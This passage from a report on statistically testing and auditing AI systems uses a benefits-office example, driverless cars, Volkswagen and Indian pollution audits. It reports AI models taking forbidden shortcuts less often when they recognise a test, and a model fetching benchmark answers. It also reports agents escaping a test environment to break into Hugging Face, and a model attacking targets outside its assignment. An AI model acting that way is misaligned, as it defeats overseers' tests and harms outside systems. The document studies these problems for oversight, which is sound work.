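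So the company has to register every attempt before the test starts, because otherwise it could leave out the ones that went badly. A forum that knows the maximum number of attempts can make each one harder to pass. If a system at the limit may have 20 attempts, and its overall chance of passing is to stay within 5%, it should have at most a 0.25% chance of passing each attempt, which takes 5,989 trials without a failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, makes a similar correction for every comparison the user runs, including those the user would rather not report.

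Repeated attempts aren't necessarily dishonest. A company that fails, finds the fault and returns with a better version is doing what the office wants. The register should record what changed between attempts, and the new version should be tested on claims the company has not seen. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the EU and Japan, gives similar advice to outside testers. They should document each change to a test and its effect on the results, and keep the items used to adjust the set-up separate from those used for the final score. The network calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

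If the company checks its results after every hundred claims and stops as soon as they look good enough, it is also making repeated attempts, each with a chance of passing by luck. Sequential tests allow for these checks in advance by requiring stronger evidence at each one. They can also save effort when the answer is clear early. *Physical AI* reports that one such test for comparing robots reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without increasing errors.

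### Driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the formula above, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20% lower would take much longer.

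| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives.

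*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such estimates relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, over which Kalra and Paddock would expect about 99 deaths, but it matters for a fleet much safer than human drivers. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test that allowed at most two deaths would need only about 580 million miles, and the fleet would pass it 87% of the time. The 11 billion figure is high mainly because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from no improvement.

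Driverless fleets have since covered enough distance to answer part of the question. Waymo, a robotaxi company, announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Earlier figures from March, reported by EVwire, showed 45 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where about 48 would have been expected. Luck can't explain this gap. With 3 crashes observed, the upper 95% limit on the fleet's underlying average is about 8, still 84% below the human figure.

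The company made these calculations itself, and the human figure is also an estimate. The record also covers several versions of the software, so pooling the miles is reasonable only if no update made the cars much worse. But the reduction in injuries is so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse it.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The total of 270 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's announcement gives no separate count of fatal crashes. At the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reports, the fleet would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

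RAND was right that nobody could collect this evidence before release. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers on public roads, so people bore the risk while the company was still measuring it. A trial at the benefits office would also expose people to a risk that was still being measured, though a caseworker can catch a wrong flag before a family loses money.

### When trials are not independent

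The formula treats the 149 claims as independent. But if they come from only ten letting agents, each with its own standard letter, software that can read one letter from an agent can probably read the rest from that agent. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, accounts for this, where *m* is the number of items from each source and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a source are, from 0 to 1. With 15 claims from each agent and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so the test provides about as much evidence as 62 independent claims. A clean result then supports a limit of nearly 5 in 100 instead of 2 in 100. Kaur points out that this is an approximation and that exact methods model the dependence directly.

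The effect is much larger in some test suites. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tend to get all the questions about a rule right or all of them wrong, so the design effect is about 40 and the suite provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems. When a test took its 100 problems from 100 different templates, scores from repeated tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Because a few sources provide little information about how sources differ, Qiu estimated *ρ* from a separate pilot. Intervals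 widened using that estimate contained the true score at least 93% of the time. The correction worked for a model's average success on one attempt, but not for its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

### When use differs from the test

A sample of last year's claims is weak evidence about next year's if the council changes the form or a new group becomes eligible. More trials don't help, because they only make the estimate for last year's claims more precise. More generally, Kaur states that without some assumption linking testing to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

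*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each combination of conditions will occur, then drawing test cases at the same rates. Existing test cases often don't match those frequencies. Kaur found a similar mismatch between two suites of harmful requests and 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts within a suite were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Some difference is expected, since the suites are meant to resemble attacks and most people aren't attackers. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check the suites against.

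Attackers cause a deeper problem because they search for failures. An attacker who finds a wording that works can share it and reuse it with a failure rate close to 100%. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and then use a statistical tool to check whether a system meets it. They exclude deliberate attacks because the tool treats failures as random events. This is reasonable for a braking system, but it would leave a large gap in a certificate for a public chatbot.

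Testers can hire skilled attackers of their own. Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. But one trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose such an expert breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the question were whether a model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. If the expert breaks 85% of the safe models too, a failed attack lowers the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and measuring them requires models already known to be unsafe or safe. Few developers report such measurements, and a model that detects the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

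Some catastrophes are too rare to measure by testing. Showing by test that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent prompts would not provide useful evidence about harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. It is not known whether an AI model's help with a biological weapon is that rare. For harms in that range, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

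### Statistical guidance

US guidance now addresses some of these problems. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting tests of language models. In February, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a test suite from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because the suite is only a sample of that population. One model may clearly beat another on a suite without clear evidence that it would do better on similar questions. The office needs to know the second kind of accuracy, because new claims will differ from last year's.

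NIST also recommends statistical models that separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and logic problems. When they repeated a question, their answers were fairly consistent on the word problems but varied more on the logic problems. An average score would not show the office that software might flag a claim one day and clear the same claim the next.

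The international network asks testers to report their uncertainty, run several trials per item and work out in advance how many items they need. Its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so a tester could follow every recommendation and still not know whether 95% confidence is enough.

The amount of testing needed depends on how bad each kind of error would be and on how likely the system was to be unsafe before the test. Kaur works through a case in which releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model gives one harmful output in 1,000 prompts and a safe model gives half as many, the test should be long enough that finding no harmful outputs raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 prompts. The conventional 2,995 prompts would raise the odds by a factor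 of only about 4.5.

Developers would have to publish more for outsiders to do such calculations. In nine public safety documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful outputs and the number of trials. In that result, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had answered each prompt five times, so readers couldn't tell what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

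### Safety cases

Industries with rare catastrophes often use a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence, such as tests, engineering analysis and records of past use. British regulators require safety cases for offshore oil installations, for example.

Testing each stage separately can take far fewer trials than testing the whole process. Suppose the office wants to show that at most 1 in 10,000 valid claims ends in a wrongful refusal. Testing this directly takes 29,956 claims without a wrongful refusal. But a wrongful refusal requires three failures: the software wrongly flags the claim, a caseworker upholds the flag, and an appeal doesn't correct it. If the office can show that these failures happen at most 1 time in 50, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, respectively,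 the product is 1 in 10,000. Testing the three separately takes 149, 59 and 29 trials without a failure, or 237 in all.

Most of that saving depends on assuming that the caseworkers' error rate holds for claims the software wrongly flagged. It may not, because those claims are probably harder than average and caseworkers may defer to the software. If caseworkers upheld half of the wrong flags and appeals missed half of the remaining errors, 1 valid claim in 200 would end in a wrongful refusal. To measure the appeals stage properly, the office would need 29 valid claims that the software had wrongly flagged and caseworkers had wrongly refused. If the software wrongly flags 1 valid claim in 50 and caseworkers uphold 1 in 20 of those flags, finding 29 would take about 29,000 valid claims, nearly as many as the direct test.

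Instead, the office could plant wrong flags and see how caseworkers and the appeals panel handle them. This takes much less testing, which is a good reason to make a safety case, but it works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The combined result is also less certain than its parts, since three separate claims, each with 95% confidence, guarantee only about 85% confidence that all three are true.

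Safety cases for frontier AI have to combine evidence that is harder to multiply together, such as expert judgment and studies of a model's internal workings. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could change the odds, so that a reviewer could reject a case if its stated certainty was higher than its evidence could support. But Kaur is not confident that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

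A safety case can also leave out an important hazard. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire risks. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so the office should pay somebody else to look for missing hazards. It should also require the company to state in advance what results would defeat its argument, such as caseworkers upholding more than 1 in 20 of the planted flags.

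## When developers or systems adapt to the test

A company that can win a contract with a good score has a reason to raise its score, and the cheapest way to do that may not improve the software. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Suppose the benefits company could raise its score on the office's test by the same amount by spending either $200,000 to make its software better at reading handwritten letters or $10,000 to study old test claims. Nobody would pay to study the old claims if nothing depended on the test. Once a contract depends on it, a careless company will pay for that study, and even a careful company may feel it has to do the same.

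In the earlier example, a company that passed had a 90% probability of being careful, because only 10 in 100 careless companies passed. If preparing for the test allows 60 in 100 careless companies to pass, that probability falls to 61%, even though the questions and the pass mark haven't changed.

Some preparation for a test is legitimate. The company might study the test, discover that its software misreads tenancy agreements and fix the problem. This benefits claimants as long as the improvement carries over to claims outside the test.

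### Test items in the training data

The crudest way to raise a score is to train on the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and six test suites, five in mathematics and one in science. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of the six suites. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%, but the model trained on the tests outscored it on one mathematics suite, 44.5% to 37.5%.

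Contamination can also happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the web, where people post test questions. Outsiders have trouble detecting it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. Testers can therefore rarely rule contamination out, though this doesn't mean every high score is contaminated.

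*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways answers can reach a system, and keeping the test secret prevents only the first.

| Route | What reaches the system | How it could happen in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded | The company trains on last year's test claims |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | The company trains on the landlords' letters attached to those claims |
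| Temporal | How the case turned out | The training data include later appeal rulings |
| Distributional | The pattern the items follow | New test claims use a template the software has seen thousands of times |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | The software finds the caseworkers' decisions in the office's records |

The last route is a real danger for the office. Its benchmark uses last year's claims and gives the software the same records it will have in service, which include last year's decisions unless somebody removes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test recognised the test and obtained its answers. Isolating the system helps, but Angulo and colleagues point to a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI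 had deliberately relaxed some safety settings for that test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Tuning and selection on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows people answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

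To see how much luck affected the scores, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is unremarkable, but a company that could choose would publish the higher score. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the study. It said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and that a company isn't treated unfairly if it submits fewer variants than its rivals. It also called the study's simulation flawed for assuming that the variants were equally good and the top one scored highest by luck, when that variant might really be better.

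This reply is good when the variants really differ. If voters prefer one variant, releasing it gives them a better model, and new votes after the release will gradually dilute any luck. But the identical copies did not differ. A margin of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A forum that decided on launch day would be using the score when luck affected it most.

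Companies can also tune a model to what voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the gain with human voters might differ. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for about 30%.

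### A favourable set-up

A company can also raise its score by choosing how to run the test, as the two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed, or by choosing the scoring rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One tester, Vals AI, therefore published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are legitimate, but a company reporting on itself could publish whichever was higher.

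The benefits company could do something similar by having its software leave difficult claims unsorted and calculating the error rate only on the rest. The office counts an unreadable output as a flag, which partly prevents this. It should also count any claim the software declines to sort as a flag.

Readers often can't tell which choices a developer made. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, mostly from AI developers and evaluation researchers. Only 13% stated the effort allowed in the test, such as the number of attempts. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the figure is rough.

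### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen went beyond tuning by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. The test followed a fixed, published speed schedule so that results would be comparable across cars, but this also made the test easy to recognise.

Regulators could not have exposed Volkswagen's software by repeating the laboratory test on more cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone didn't explain the excess. Volkswagen blamed technical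 problems for over a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen's engineers designed the cheating, so its discovery was strong evidence against the company. An AI model, however, may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. In that case, the office should ask whether the company looked for such behavior and what it did about any it found.

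### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model scored highest within each closed-source family.

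That study measured what models can do when asked. A model might never consider the question unprompted, or might consider it without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

How often models mention, unprompted, that they might be being tested depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary coding work, the share was 9.6%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which studied how models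 respond to hints about preferred answers, found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Written reasoning can also understate awareness because models don't always put it into words, as Anthropic noted about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

There is less evidence about how awareness of being tested affects behavior, and it is mixed. Anthropic reported that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5. But in a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative.

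For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company barely estimates how much those choices changed or in which direction. The objection is fair because a forum can't correct a test result without knowing both.

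When a model suspects it is being tested, it isn't obvious whether the test will overstate or understate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated security tasks. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the test overstated the danger. The institute couldn't yet tell whether that was the reason.

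### From behavior under test to behavior in use

Suppose a system recognises a share *a* of test items. It fails at rate *r*<sub>1</sub> on those and at rate *r*<sub>0</sub> on the rest. The test then shows a failure rate of

*t* = *a* × *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *r*<sub>0</sub>

while the rate in real use is close to *r*<sub>0</sub>, if the system rarely mistakes real work for a test. If the benefits software recognised 80% of test claims, wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of those and 5 in 100 of the others, the test would show 1.8 in 100. The company would pass. With 50,000 valid claims a year, the office would expect 900 wrong flags and get 2,500.

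If the system never fails when it recognises a test, its failure rate in use, *r*<sub>0</sub>, is *t*/(1 − *a*), where *t* is its failure rate under test and *a* is the share of tests it recognises. At the 50.6% that Apollo found, the rate in use would be about twice the rate under test. That correction would be manageable, but it assumes that the model recognised only the tests it mentioned recognising. If the real share were 95%, the rate in use would be 20 times the rate under test. More trials would make *t* more precise but would not resolve the uncertainty about *a*. The tests a system fails to recognise may also be the mild ones, which would make them a poor guide to its behaviour in an extreme situation.

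Some evaluators have treated such results with caution. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehavior it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized them as tests, according to the model's system card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

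In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor. OpenAI checked this result by leaving out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, and the reduction was 57%. So test awareness that the models mentioned doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't mention still might.

### Remedies and their costs

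**Secret and rotating items.** New items prevent a company from passing the test by memorising old ones. But they are expensive to judge, and the smallest groups file far fewer valid claims in a year than the roughly 970 that the office's fairer test needs. The items may also stop being secret after the first test. Singh and colleagues note that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every question sent to those models. To prevent this, the office would have to run the software on its own computers or retire each item after one use.

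Comparing scores on old and new items can expose gaming. Angulo and colleagues suggest changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers, and reporting both scores. If the benefits software wrongly flagged about 1% of 970 old claims and 3% of 970 altered ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The tester has to choose the alterations before seeing any scores and check that the altered claims aren't harder to judge.

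**Unannounced tests.** The office could mix invented claims into ordinary work so the company couldn't prepare a special version for test day. Somebody would have to stop the invented claims from triggering payments. Spreading each group's 970 invented claims over a year would mean about 19 a week. In the smallest group, which files about 8 valid claims a week, the invented claims would outnumber the real ones and might be easy to spot.

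Replaying real work avoids some of this. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks with the new model and simulated the responses of its tools. When another AI model tried to pick the original run from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart). The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, but only a developer or deployer with records of past use can run this kind of test, and benefits records contain sensitive personal data.

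*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should define metrics and criteria themselves instead of checking the ones a company has selected. Choosing the measures at random makes them harder to game. Suppose the office publishes 12 measures and the auditor picks 4 at random. A company that has neglected 3 of the 12 has about a 75% chance of being tested on at least one of them, at a third of the cost of testing everything. However, results are harder to compare across companies, and an auditor who is free to choose the measures can be arbitrary or misreport what it found.

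**Checks on live use.** This remedy caught Volkswagen, and it is the only one of the four that measures the behavior people care about. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite METR, an independent evaluator, as saying that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough alone to hold developers accountable. For the benefits office, checking for wrong flags would add little work because caseworkers already decide every flagged claim. The office handles nearly 1,000 valid claims a week, so software with a true wrong-flag rate of 5 in 100 would produce about 48 wrong flags in the first week instead of the 19 that the limit allows. In the smallest group, the same difference would take around six months to become clear.

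Faulty claims that the software misses are harder to count, since nobody looks at them again unless the office pays caseworkers to check a random sample. Some wrong flags would also go unnoticed if caseworkers deferred to the software. Frontier developers face similar limits at a larger scale. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power, but it also reports that the model's written reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than its predecessor's did. Live checks also find a failure only after it has happened, which is tolerable for a delayed housing claim that a caseworker can correct but not for help with a biological weapon.

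### Fair notice and hidden items

Most of these remedies depend on the company not knowing something about the test, but the company also needs fair notice of the standard it must meet. The office can largely achieve both by publishing the requirement and keeping the test items secret.

| Published before the test | Held back until afterwards |
|---|---|
| The limit, the confidence level and the number of errors allowed | The test claims |
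| The population of claims and the sampling method | Which claims the draw selected |
| The scoring rules, with worked examples | The dates of unannounced tests |
| Every measure the auditor may use | The measures the auditor picks this time |

The hidden part must not be stricter than the published part. If the office announces a random sample of housing claims and then tests only the hardest handwritten ones, it has broken its word, and the company can't tell this from its score. The office could leave a sealed copy of the items with a third party before the test, so a court could later check how it chose them.

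A company that fails also needs some way to appeal. The office could show it only the claims marked as errors, perhaps 13 or 20, so that it could argue that the caseworkers had judged some of them wrongly. The office would then replace those claims before testing the company again. Showing the company the whole test would mean replacing all 970 claims.

The compromise works best when the test is a true sample of the work. A company that tunes its software to the known population will then also improve the service. The office has to hide the individual claims only to prevent memorising. European car regulators did something similar after the Volkswagen scandal. Since 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The route rules and limits are public, but traffic and weather make every drive different. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory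 limit for nitrogen oxides, because variable conditions and portable instruments make the results less exact and carmakers wanted time to adapt. An office that made its test less predictable might also have to allow a wider margin or run more trials.

Frontier developers can't rely on hidden test items as much. Testers have no population of real catastrophes to sample, so they choose items by their own judgment of which dangers matter, and a developer that fails may reasonably dispute that judgment. Showing the developer the items could spoil the test and, if they concern weapons, spread dangerous information. A model may also recognise that a hidden item is a test. A reviewer independent of both the testers and the developer, with access to the items, the answers and the model's behavior in use, could at least settle whether the test matched the published requirement.

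## Who checks, what they see and when a finding expires

A reviewer can settle such disputes only if it sees enough of the evidence and has no reason to favour one side. The same applies to whoever first tests the benefits company. That tester could be the company itself, a paid outside auditor or a government body.

The company is best placed to find a fault, if it wants to, because it has the logs, the complaints and the engineers who know which parts of the software are fragile. But the office learns only what the company passes on, and a company that deletes complaints won't report doing so. An outside auditor can repeat the company's tests and ask staff whether they follow the written procedures, but it usually can't examine what the company refuses to show, and it may lose the client after a harsh report.

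Government testers may know things about attackers that no private auditor does, and the law can let them demand access. But their remit is often narrow. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the country's AI Security Institute focuses on security risks from advanced AI, so it would be unlikely to test a benefits product. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left US federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. Official tests can also miss what others find, as the laboratory test of Volkswagen's cars did.

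### Four levels of assurance

How much an outside auditor can detect depends largely on access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | What they might conclude | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Now |
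| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, safety documents, test logs and staff | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't deceiving them | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
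| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

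The company that deletes complaints would probably pass an AAL-1 audit, because the auditors would accept its written statements. At AAL-2, they would interview staff and might hear about the deletions. If managers had coached the staff and altered the records, the auditors might not discover the deletions below AAL-3.

An assurance level such as AAL-3 describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, not how well the company did. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertised its level without the conclusion would be telling buyers only how thorough the audit was.

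When an auditor finds nothing, the chance that a company is still hiding a serious fault depends on how often the audit catches such faults. Suppose 30 in 100 companies are hiding one. An audit that catches 20% of them would clear the other 24 along with the 70 sound companies, so 26% of the cleared companies would have a hidden fault. If the audit caught 80%, that share would be 8%.

Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes, so published findings will probably be favourable at every level. The fixes are good for safety, but readers won't know how bad the problems were. Audit reports should therefore list the serious faults that the company has since fixed.

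The estimate for AAL-2 now looks slightly optimistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later investigation at OpenAI took six days on site. Both gave outsiders unusually good access, but neither lasted the months that AAL-2 requires. The chief executives of both companies have since promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic's has promised to make the arrangement permanent. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

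### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit can be right about one product and still mislead about the company's risks. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, all possible in the benefits case. The auditor might examine the company's best product while other customers use a cheaper version with weaker checks. Somebody might change a setting after the audit. The software and the caseworkers might each do well alone but badly together, because caseworkers trust the flags too much. Or the product might be secure while the server that stores claimants' bank details is not.

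To avoid such errors, auditors would combine evidence about models and other software, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware records may show unexplained use of computing power, which could point to a system that nobody told the auditors about. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under, helps auditors judge how far to believe the document.

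The escape of AI agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 is a strong argument for this approach. The agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

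A verdict on a whole company is harder to make precise. The office can say exactly what "2 wrong flags in 100" means, but auditors have no agreed way to combine test results, hardware records and interviews into one conclusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more research. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain if auditors had a larger role. For now, it would be more honest for auditors to list separate findings, each with its own level, than to give an overall rating.

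### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good access helps little if the auditor has a reason to hide what it finds. The best evidence is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an annual audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

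The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost a typical plant about 40,000 rupees.

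The researchers had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, low enough to suggest compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. In 29% of cases, auditors reported a reading within the limit when the true level was above it.

The results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were even worse. Duflo and colleagues report in their research summary that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 93 passed, but at most 41 of those 93 complied. The audits therefore gave the regulator almost no information, because a plant that passed had at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for any plant picked at random.

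The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The improvement held among auditors who worked under both systems, so it did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

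Because the researchers changed several things at once, they could not measure how much each change contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and rechecks are weaker if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients. Judging an AI company is harder than measuring chimney smoke, and two honest AI auditors might disagree.

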